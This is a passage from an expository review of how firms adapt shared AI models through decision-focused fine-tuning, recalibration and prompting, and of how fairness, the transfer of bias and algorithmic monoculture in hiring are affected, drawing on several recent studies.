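$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial K}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \hat P} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat P}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is 2. The second is 1, because the promise rises one for one with the forecast, and the third is computed as in ordinary neural-network training. The firm moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, then goes on to the next example. Lowering the cost also lowers the regret, because the cost of the best action in hindsight doesn't depend on the weights. If the wind had allowed 0.8, the first factor would have been −1. A forecast that is 0.2 too high therefore changes the weights twice as much as one that is 0.2 too low, whereas with squared error both changes would be the same size.

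Many optimisers have no formula for the best action, so Raeth and Ludwig differentiate the condition that defines it, which is that the slope of the expected cost is zero. *DT²* (2026) points out that having to differentiate through the optimiser can limit which models a firm can use.

The firm can update every weight or only a small added set, such as the low-rank matrices described earlier. Either way it needs something to stop the model from forgetting the rest of its job. When Raeth and Ludwig trained a network on decision costs alone, its actions stayed good but its forecasts drifted to absurd extremes. They therefore minimise

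$$(1 - w)\,S + w\,K,$$

where $S$ is a standard score for probability forecasts and $w$ is the weight on the firm's costs. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a recipe for language models that choose among options, adds penalties for drifting away from the original model. It rewards the correct option, though, and takes no account of what a wrong one costs.

### Why accuracy near the threshold matters most

The cost-loss firm is a harder case, because its cost doesn't change until the forecast crosses its threshold. One way round this is to smooth the decision during training. Suppose a grower can pay 25 to avoid a frost loss of 100, and trains as if it bought protection with probability

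$$s(q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q - 0.25)/0.02}}$$

when the forecast risk is $q$. If the true risk is $r$, the slope of the expected cost is $(25 - 100r)\,s'(q)$, and $s'(q)$ is large only near the threshold of 0.25. Now imagine two equally common kinds of night:

| | Cold nights | Mild nights |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of frost | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Forecast risk | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Extra cost to the grower from the error | 0 | 5 |
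| Slope of the squared error | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Slope of the smoothed cost | −1.2 | 17.5 |

Training on squared error gives the cold nights three times as much weight as the mild ones, even though a better forecast on cold nights would save this grower nothing. Decision-focused training gives the mild nights about 14 times as much weight as the cold ones. A second grower whose protection costs 50 would want the opposite weighting, because the forecast error costs that grower 20 on cold nights and nothing on mild ones.

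A wrong decision does more harm the further the true risk is from the threshold, so the most valuable corrections move a forecast to the correct side of the threshold when the true risk is far from it.

### What decision-aware training gained in practice

Raeth and Ludwig tested their method on forecasters that produce many possible outcomes instead of one. The forecasters were small networks trained from scratch, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a large shared model.

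In the first test, an offshore wind farm in the Norwegian North Sea commits to an output six hours ahead. Turbines shut down for safety in very strong winds, so output drops from its maximum to zero. Such winds make up about 5% of observations, so ordinary training gives them little weight. With $w = 0.9$, one kind of network reduced the operator's costs in strong winds by 11% and improved the forecast score there by 12%, but costs across all conditions barely changed.

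The results for strong winds also overstate the method's benefit somewhat, since a model that predicts storms more often will score better on the days when storms came. But the overall forecast score improved too, which suggests the network wasn't simply raising false alarms. A second kind of network already handled strong winds well, and its costs in strong winds fell consistently only under the heaviest penalty.

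The second test concerned day-ahead frost protection in Berlin. Frost occurred in about a quarter of the observations, so the model had already learned the range around freezing from ordinary training, and decision-aware training hardly lowered costs. At best, it brought predicted costs about 15% closer to actual costs. But Raeth and Ludwig compare the two case by case, which can reward overconfidence. If an unprotected crop has a 30% chance of losing 100, predicting the expected loss of 30 misses the actual loss by 42 on average, while predicting zero misses it by only 30.

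### Cheaper ways to adapt

If the first grower in the frost example has records of how often frost follows each forecast, it can make the right choice on both kinds of night without training anything, by raising its cut-off from 0.25 to 0.35. Recalibration would replace a forecast of 0.30 with 0.20 and a forecast of 0.40 with 0.70, which also works for the second grower. Neither method can separate two kinds of night that get the same forecast.

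In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared several such options for language models. A typed decision model gives a probability for each possible answer on a list the firm supplies. A bank could use one to route customers' messages and have staff handle any message on which the model is less than 90% confident. The tests covered requests to digital assistants (two datasets), financial news, hate speech and types of question. Vendors had given the models "decision training", which here means practice at choosing the right answer, not training on any firm's regret.

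This training sometimes made a model worse. Nimble-9B is the open model Qwen3.5-9B plus a low-rank adapter that its vendor trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. On requests to assistants, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than the original model's did. But on financial news, it scored 12 points lower out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. It labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences as positive, against 159 for the original. When Nimble was at least 90% confident, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the original, so an investment firm that accepted all such answers without review would have been better off with the original.

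For another model, Tev1-4B, the prompt format explained nearly all of an apparent 10-point gain from decision training on the same task. Iqbal and colleagues had used Tev1's own prompt format for both Tev1-4B and the original model it was trained from. With a plain multiple-choice prompt instead, the original model's score rose by 9.6 points and the gap disappeared. A firm should therefore try a few prompts before it pays for training.

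Recalibration also worked when the firm had labelled examples. It cut Nimble's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 percentage points to 3.5 on financial news test sets with altered class proportions.

A change in a firm's customers can shift those proportions and make the model's probabilities wrong. Suppose one message in ten is normally a complaint, and a calibrated model gives a certain message a 20% chance of being one. After a service outage, four messages in ten are complaints. By Bayes' rule, the same message now has a 60% chance of being a complaint, but the unchanged model still gives it 20%.

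Iqbal and colleagues simulated moderate changes of this kind. Averaged over 2,000 changes, the calibration error of Jev, a commercial typed decision model, grew by at most one percentage point more than that of a classifier trained for the task. Individual changes could have far worse effects, and one raised the error rate by 22 percentage points among the hate-speech answers that passed Jev's confidence threshold. A bank therefore still has to check its own threshold after an outage, even though the averages are reassuring for a vendor with many customers.

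### Fine-tuning on past choices

Firms that can't write down what their mistakes cost can use past decisions instead of a cost function. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a moral choice. Each of 132 people had chosen 40 times which of two patients should receive a kidney, given the patients' ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependants. The researchers fine-tuned four open language models with low-rank adapters on 30 decisions per person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of human decisions that each model predicted correctly.

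| | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning moved the models' choices much closer to people's. Before fine-tuning, the models chose lighter drinkers less often than people did, and patients with fewer dependants more often. Both differences shrank. The models also began to choose the coin flip, which none had done before, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

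Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn people's more nuanced preferences. The test itself may also have limited the models' accuracy, because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding. When two people disagree about similar patients, no model can predict both choices. The decision tree, a simple set of if-then rules fitted to the same data, did about as well as the best language model, so a hospital with a few neat columns of data might not need a foundation model for such a task.

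### Why firms with little data keep more error

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to fine-tuning than it used to be. Iqbal and colleagues ran their open models on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Preparing the data can be a much larger obstacle. Qian and colleagues cite a report that refining the legal questions for CoCounsel, the assistant mentioned earlier, took 4,000 hours, or eight minutes per question. A small law firm lacks the questions and the staff for this work.

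Fine-tuning also depends on what access the firm has to the model. A firm that uploads its data to a provider that keeps the weights can send the gradient of its own costs back through the model only if the provider's service allows it. Otherwise, it could still adjust its decision threshold or recalibrate the model's outputs.

With few examples, even a simple correction can do more harm than good. Suppose the shared model is 1°C too warm for an orchard on nights near freezing, on top of random errors with a standard deviation of 4°C. The grower estimates this bias from $n$ past nights and subtracts it. The correction itself then has a typical error of $4/\sqrt{n}$ degrees, which is 1°C after 16 nights, no better than leaving the forecast alone, and 0.4°C after 100. An orchard with five such nights a year would need about three years to break even and 20 years to reach 0.4°C. A company with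 20 orchards on similar land could reach 0.4°C in one year if the errors at its sites were independent. The small grower is therefore left with more *residual error*, the error that remains after adaptation, although both start from the same shared model.

Iqbal and colleagues measured how many labelled examples a firm would need before its own model beat Jev, which needs none. DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, needed 100 to 250 for hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 for a set of assistant requests with 64 categories. On another set, with 150 categories, it did not clearly beat Jev even with nearly 15,000 examples. A low-rank adapter on Qwen3.5-4B needed far fewer. It beat Jev with 100 examples on two datasets and with at most 2,500 on the other three, though only barely on the set with 150 categories. A firm with a few dozen examples would probably do best to use a ready-made model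 and accept its errors.

Decision-focused training may narrow this gap for a firm that can write down its costs. In an artificial task, Raeth and Ludwig varied the training set from 400 to 12,800 examples. Decision-focused training reduced decision costs more when there was less data, and made no difference to them at 12,800 examples, where ordinary training was already good enough. *DFF* (2025) proposes decision-focused fine-tuning for limited data. Someone must still specify the costs, choose $w$ and maintain a separate model for each decision-maker, and small firms are the least likely to employ such a person.

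### The fine-tuning game

How much a firm fine-tunes the model also depends on what it earns by doing so. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a provider and a specialist firm. The two players first bargain over the share $\delta$ of revenue that goes to the provider. The provider then builds a general model with performance $x_0$, and the specialist adds $x_1$ by fine-tuning it. In the simplest version, revenue equals total performance, $x_0 + x_1$, and the two investments cost $c_0 x_0^2$ and $c_1 x_1^2$.

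The specialist moves last and maximises $(1 - \delta)(x_0 + x_1) - c_1 x_1^2$. The provider anticipates this and maximises $\delta(x_0 + x_1) - c_0 x_0^2$. Setting both slopes to zero gives

$$x_0 = \frac{\delta}{2c_0}, \qquad x_1 = \frac{1 - \delta}{2c_1}.$$

The larger the provider's share, the less the specialist adapts. If improvements cost the specialist twice as much as the provider ($c_0 = 1$, $c_1 = 2$), the outcomes are:

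| Provider's share | General performance | Added by specialist | Total | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

A specialist that could dictate the terms would still give the provider a third of the revenue. Doing so raises the specialist's profit from 0.125 to 0.167, because it gives the provider a reason to build a better model. Joint profit is highest when the provider gets two thirds. Laufer and colleagues find that several standard rules for fair bargaining, including Nash's, lead to revenue sharing even when one side's costs are vastly higher than the other's. Either side can walk away, and a provider with only one specialist would then earn nothing.

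When there are many specialists, Laufer and colleagues sort firms by what they do with the finished general model. Contributors improve it before selling their product, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers stay out. If a firm's profit has a single peak as it invests more, its group usually depends on whether its share of revenue would cover its costs with no further investment, and whether a little investment would bring in more than it costs. The firm contributes if both are true and abstains if neither is. If only the first is true, it free-rides. If only the second is true, it contributes when some larger investment would make it profitable and otherwise abstains.

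A free-rider doesn't correct the shared model's errors, so its customers get all of them. "Performance" in the game means whatever brings in revenue, so a contributor has no reason to correct an error that harms only people who don't pay it, such as rejected job applicants. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that judging social welfare would mean including consumers and others outside the bargain.

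### When the firms compete

Qian and colleagues add competition between two firms that buy from the same provider. Fine-tuning on $V$ units of data raises a firm's quality by $V$. It costs the firm $p_F V$ in fees and $c_V V^2$ in data preparation. Suppose, as a simplification, that each unit of data brings in a fixed amount $b$. The firm then stops at

$$V = \frac{b - p_F}{2c_V},$$

so one whose data are twice as hard to prepare uses half as much. Qian and colleagues don't examine such differences, because their two firms are identical.

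Researchers have studied how competition and subsidies affect how much firms fine-tune. When firms compete harder on price, they earn less from each sale and have less reason to improve quality. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which offsets some of the loss. If computing and data preparation are cheap, quality still falls far enough to leave consumers worse off despite the lower prices. If either is expensive, consumers gain. Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers and the provider but lowers the firms' profits.

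Subsidies for computing always raise quality, but the benefit to consumers can exceed the public cost only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When computing is expensive, a subsidy can even reduce the firms' profits, because they spend more on preparing data and the provider charges more for use of the model. Cheaper computing doesn't solve the problem for a firm held back by its data.

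### Fairness after firms have adapted

Liu and colleagues proposed the Equitable Objective but left fine-tuning for fairness across firms to future work. Raeth and Ludwig's method gives each decision-maker its own model and never weighs one firm's losses against another's, so it doesn't address fairness across firms either.

Fine-tuning can change which firm most needs help from the provider. Suppose the shared model leaves two firms with regrets of 10 and 6. The first has enough data to cut its regret to 2 by fine-tuning, while the second can't fine-tune at all. At $q = 1$, a provider that sets weights using the regrets before fine-tuning gives the first firm's losses 1.7 times as much weight as the second's. If it used the regrets after fine-tuning, it would give the second firm's losses three times as much weight as the first's.

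To do that, the provider would have to know both how well each firm can adapt and how much errors cost it. Doing so would also weaken firms' reasons to adapt, since a firm that paid to reduce its own regret would lose priority in the next version of the shared model.

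## Which biases survive adaptation

Firms have little reason to correct some errors, such as stereotypes about job applicants. The *bias transfer hypothesis* is that the social biases a model learns in pretraining reappear in the systems firms build on it. Steed, Panda and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) and found it only partly right.

Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, for two tasks: identifying people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they weakened the biases in some copies of the model, added random noise to others, and left others without any pretraining. These changes barely affected the finished classifiers' biases. However strongly the researchers debiased the model, the occupation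 classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

The fine-tuning data explained much more of the classifier's bias than the original model's bias did. When an occupation had 10% more biographies using "she", the classifier's recognition rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large cut in the original model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

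Cleaning the fine-tuning data didn't help much either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Removing every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" eliminated the bias only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, probably because it had learned from the web that people use the word as an insult.

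### Biases that the new data never touch

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear model to explain how a bias can survive fine-tuning. The model multiplies each feature of a case $x$ by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability with the function $\sigma$. After each example with the correct answer $y$, training changes the weights by

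$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\big)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The change is a multiple of $x$, so if a feature is zero in every example, its weight never moves.

Suppose the shared model subtracts 2 from an applicant's log-odds of success for a career gap, and an employer fine-tunes it on 500 past applicants, none of whom had a gap. Fine-tuning leaves the penalty unchanged, so when someone with a gap applies, the model still divides their predicted odds of success by $e^2$, or about 7.4. More generally, if the model has 4,096 features, fine-tuning on 500 examples doesn't change how it weights at least 3,596 independent combinations of them.

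Salman and colleagues found much the same in image classifiers, which are not linear. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set, trained a model on it, then adapted the model to other tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture often made the adapted model misclassify it. The effect was smaller when they fine-tuned all the weights than when they retrained only the last layer.

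Next they scattered squares at random through the new training pictures, so that a square no longer indicated anything. This removed the bias when they fine-tuned the whole model, but not completely when they trained only the last layer.

A more realistic test used photographs of faces. The original data contained mostly older men and younger women, so the model learned to treat men as old. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of young and old women did not correct this, whichever weights the researchers trained. Adding equal numbers of young and old men did not fully correct it either when they trained only the last layer. An employer that balances its own data can therefore still inherit a bias from the shared model.

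### Prompting keeps the pattern of bias

Prompting changes no weights, so one would expect more of the bias to survive. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested this on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. In the main task, the model had to decide which of two people, such as a doctor or a nurse, a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first with plain text completion and then with multiple-choice prompts.

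The two sets of biases were strongly correlated in all four models, at 0.94 or more. Correlations were also high in a question-answering task, at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. But the question-answering results come from one small model, and the age figure compares only two groups over five runs. With two groups, almost any consistent difference gives a correlation close to 1.

A high correlation means that the same occupations stay biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias can still shrink. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average gender bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation was still 0.94. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the original bias causes the later one.

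They then tried several prompts meant to reduce bias. The table shows average gender bias in per cent, where zero is ideal. It leaves out Mistral because the paper's starting figures for that model are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, which looks like a copying error.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.8 | 9.9 | 28.2 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 11.8 | 29.7 |
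| Model first explains possible stereotypes | 29.0 | 9.0 | 30.9 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Statement that reverses the stereotype | 18.1 | 29.0 | 15.5 |

Telling a model to avoid bias did almost nothing. Reversing the stereotype reduced bias in two models but left Llama 3 70B three times as biased, in the opposite direction.

Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt worked consistently. They judge the prompts mainly by whether the correlation falls. This seems too harsh on the placeholder method, which reduced the size of the gender bias in every model. But the method also cut Falcon's accuracy from 93% to 77% and left the correlation for age at 0.97 in the question-answering task. A firm would have to test any such prompt on its own model and task.

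### When models lose their ranking

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found no such link in CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions. Many systems that answer questions about pictures use a CLIP model to process the images. The researchers chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model and trained only a small network between the two. They then compared bias before and after in 28 ways, varying the measure, the task and the characteristic, such as gender or skin tone.

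None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance 6% of the time. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could have missed moderate links, but most of the correlations were weak.

Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging. Each connecting network learned from the same data to provide input to the same language model, so all ten systems ended up representing images in nearly the same way. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that the original bias is largely irrelevant to the bias after adaptation.

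That goes too far, because models that have become alike can all be biased. Suppose model A favours men by 40 percentage points for surgeons and 60 for carpenters, and favours women by 40 for nurses, while model B's biases are half as large. After adaptation, both favour men by 30 and 45 points and women by 30. A firm that chose B for its smaller biases would have gained nothing, as in the CLIP study. But each model's biases keep their direction and relative sizes, so the measure that Sivakumar and colleagues used would give a perfect correlation. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be true.

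The studies also differed in how much new data they used. Sivakumar and colleagues put at most 100 examples in a prompt, while the networks in the CLIP study trained on 558,000 captioned images and then on further question-and-answer data. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models in which the original bias mattered only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or themselves biased. Small firms may therefore inherit more of the shared model's social bias, as well as keeping more residual error.

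A provider can also do more than the RoBERTa experiments suggested. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three newer language models to reduce the gap between the probabilities of answering "women" and "men" to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The training also penalised changes to the models' behaviour on neutral text. The researchers then used the models to predict credit risk, employment and income. Gender gaps shrank in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, both when the models only supplied features and when they were fine-tuned.

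One likely reason for the better result is that the training questions, like the later decisions, were about money and work. Steed and colleagues instead used a general method that removed gender associations from the model's word representations. A provider that expects lenders among its customers could also train its model on financial questions, though Arzaghi and colleagues tested only gender, with two categories.

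### What a provider's audit tells a firm

A firm that only writes prompts, as most organisations in the survey of AI agents did, can use a provider's bias audit to decide which groups and occupations to test, though the audit is a poor guide to how large the bias will be. A firm that fine-tunes the model on plenty of its own data may learn very little about the finished system from the audit. *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, a thesis from the University of Edinburgh, found that the most widely used fairness measure for language models did not predict the results in later applications.

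An overall score can also hide the bias that matters to a particular firm. Among the 29 CLIP models that Ramos and colleagues examined, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures containing guitars. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten copies of a small language model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' overall bias scores differed by at most 4 percentage points, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19. A new version of a shared model could therefore treat some people quite differently even if its published score hardly changes.

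The choice of test also matters. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 snapshots of models in training and found that stereotypes appeared early, within the first 7% of pretraining in one case, and then changed little. But *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that, by its own measure, bias in another model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 51.5% after post-training.

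*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training often reduces open prejudice but leaves subtler forms in place. In one study it covers, models showed little racial bias when a prompt named someone's race, but a substantial bias against text written in African American English. A provider that tested only prompts naming a race would find little bias, but an employer that used the model to read cover letters could still disadvantage Black applicants.

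The firm therefore has to audit its own system, which is difficult if it makes few decisions about a group. Suppose a model selects half of all applicants, whatever their group, and the firm treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning. If only 20 applicants belong to a minority, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance about 13% of the time. If the model instead selects only 35% of minority applicants and still selects half of the others, the audit will miss the problem about 40% of the time. With 200 minority applicants, false alarms would almost disappear.

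*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests suited to each group's size. These tests also show when a group is too small to draw a conclusion from. If customers agreed to share their results, a provider could pool them to get larger samples.

### Scoring the reasoning for fairness

One remedy, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, has worked across several tasks without retraining the shared model. Asking for such reasoning does not by itself make a model fairer. In the Apple study's figures, it raised Llama 3 8B's average gender bias from 28% to 34%, although the paper's text describes the change as an improvement.

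Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a small language model to score each step of another model's reasoning for fairness. They generated 255,000 steps from questions designed to tempt models into stereotyping, and had GPT-4o-mini label each step as biased or unbiased. To make a decision, the larger model answers the same question 32 times. If $r_k$ is the average fairness score of the steps in answer $k$, that answer gets a vote in proportion to

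$$e^{r_k/\tau}.$$

The smaller the setting $\tau$, the more fairness counts. In one example, a model had to judge whether a defendant was likely to reoffend. One answer treated race as irrelevant, scored 0.931 and concluded that the risk was low. Another counted the defendant's race against him, scored 0.699 and concluded that the risk was high. At $\tau = 0.2$, the first answer gets 3.2 times the weight of the second, so it could outweigh three answers like the second. At $\tau = 0.8$, it would get only 1.3 times the weight.

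Hall and colleagues tested this Fairness Reward Model on three tasks it had not been trained on. It reduced the gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending by 25–75% without lowering accuracy. It also narrowed gaps related to religion and sexual orientation by up to 40% in moderating online comments, and gender gaps by more than 20% in identifying occupations from biographies. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes helped too, but substantially reduced accuracy.

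The remaining gaps could be very large. For comments that mentioned Christians or Muslims, the difference in error rates started at more than 60 percentage points and fell by just over 10.

The scorer also worked with answers from Mistral 7B, although it had been trained only on reasoning from Llama models. It cut the gender gap in the biographies by about a third. In predicting reoffending, it improved accuracy and the combined measure of error gaps, but the gap in correctly identifying people who reoffended was wider than with a simple majority vote. The researchers also used a $\tau$ of 0.01 for Mistral instead of 0.2, so a firm may have to adjust the method to its model.

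The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labellers on 75% of steps, while the humans, three of the paper's authors, agreed with each other on 88%. The model tended to mark any mention of a group as biased, even when the step only repeated facts from the question. The scorer also gives every step equal weight. In one case, an answer that mentioned a racial stereotype and then disregarded it scored slightly lower than one that relied on the stereotype.

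Subtle bias is harder for the method to detect because the labels mostly identify open stereotyping. Hall and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. If a model marks down an applicant because of her dialect but writes only that she lacks experience, the reasoning contains nothing for the scorer to flag. Weighting the votes also cannot change the result if all 32 answers reject her.

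## When firms sharing a model reject the same people

If one employer's model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can usually try another employer, but this helps much less if the second employer's model makes the same mistake. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and *systemic rejection* means that every firm a person applies to rejects them. Whether monoculture leads to systemic rejection depends on how much the algorithms' errors overlap, which cannot be inferred from the accuracy of any one algorithm.

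### Why employers might all choose the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can also hurt employers. In their model, firms hire in random order from one pool of candidates. Each firm gets a ranking, either from a shared algorithm or from its own human evaluator, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the humans, but every firm that uses it gets the same ranking, while the humans make independent mistakes.

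Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For each human evaluator the figures are 50%, 25% and 25%. A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses a human |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 40.0% | 47.5% |
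| Firm uses a human | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it, and one of them hires the good candidate 80% of the time. If both had used humans, the figure would have been 81.25%, because when the firms rank candidates separately, the second can hire a good candidate the first missed, whereas a good candidate who comes third in a shared ranking has no chance at either firm.

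### Measuring whether failures coincide

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure that starts from the applicants. Their homogenization ratio compares how often all $k$ firms fail the same person with how often this would happen if the firms' failures were independent:

$$H = \frac{\Pr[\text{all } k \text{ firms fail the person}]}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr[\text{firm } i \text{ fails the person}]}.$$

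A failure can be a wrong decision or, where nobody can say which decision was right, a rejection. If two firms each fail 20% of people, we would expect both to fail the same 4% by chance. If they actually fail the same 10%, the ratio of actual to expected shared failures is 2.5.

The highest possible ratio depends on the failure rates and the number of firms. In this example it is 5, because at most 20% of people can fail at both firms. If each firm rejected 80% of applicants, the ratio could not exceed 1.25, even if both rejected exactly the same people. For the five employers described at the start, who each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants, the ratio could reach 10,000. Ratios from different settings are therefore hard to compare, and in a competitive job market a ratio of 1.2 can mean that firms reject almost all the same people.

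Bommasani, Creel and colleagues also define a group version of their measure, which uses each group's failure rate at each firm. It can miss much of the overlap between the people each firm fails. If two firms each fail 20% of men and 20% of women, the group ratio is 1, even if both fail exactly the same individuals.

### Sharing data and sharing a foundation model

The same paper tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. One set of experiments used small models trained on tables of personal data. From American census records, the models predicted whether someone had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. From 1,000 German credit contracts, they predicted the quality and size of the loan. In one condition all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other each learned from different people drawn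 from the same population.

Sharing the records generally raised the ratio, although error rates were almost the same in both conditions. There were exceptions, partly because few people fail on every task, so the count is unstable. In the census data, the ratio for individuals was higher than the ratio for racial groups, which stayed close to 1.

The results for foundation models were mixed. In a vision test, models judged from photographs of celebrities whether each person was wearing earrings and, separately, a necklace. Some models were built on the image model CLIP, while others had the same architecture but were trained from scratch. Among those built on CLIP, the ratio was higher when the researchers froze CLIP's features and trained only a last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole model. This fits the finding that bias tends to survive last-layer training more than full fine-tuning.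 But the models trained from scratch, which shared no foundation model, had the highest ratio.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues suspect that these models picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training data protected the others. If so, the models trained from scratch did share a component, a single narrow dataset.

In a language test with RoBERTa, frozen features again gave the highest ratio. A lightweight method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, so the number of weights that two systems share is a poor guide to how often they fail together. The texts came from different people, so this test could compare only groups, not individuals. Also, spotting earrings and necklaces are different tasks, whereas competing employers often judge the same person for much the same job.

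### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million real job applications, made by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applications went through pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games. The company supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

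The company had 555 separate models, none of which used a foundation model. It trained them all on data from its own games, which measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, it used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of good candidates and contrasted them with random profiles from its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. For the average position, it recommended 58.2% of applicants.

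The researchers do not know the employers' final decisions. They treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for any recruiter to read. Most of the employers whose revenue is known are large companies, and the jobs were mainly white-collar.

### The four-fifths rule, pooled and position by position

American regulators have a rule of thumb for deciding when a difference in selection rates deserves scrutiny. Under the *four-fifths rule*, the difference counts as adverse impact if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to put down to chance. To check the second condition, the researchers use the standard test

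$$z = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = p(1-p)\,(1/n_1 + 1/n_2).$$

Here $s_1$ is the selection rate of the group in question and $n_1$ is its number of applicants, $s_2$ and $n_2$ are the same figures for the most selected group, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. $\sigma$ is the typical gap that chance alone would produce, and $z$ has to be at least 1.96. If a firm selects 40% of one group and 60% of another, the impact ratio is 0.67. With 100 applicants in each group, $z$ is 2.83 and the firm fails the test. With 20 in each, $z$ is 1.26, and chance could easily explain the gap. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

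Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the pooled figures pass. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had pooled the data the same way and also found no problem.

Pooling can hide large differences, though. Suppose one position accepts 40% of Black and 60% of white applicants, while another does the reverse. With equal numbers of applicants, the pooled ratio is 1. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues argue that each position needs its own test, since American guidelines define discrimination job by job. They tested positions at which at least 30 applicants had reported their race:

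| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

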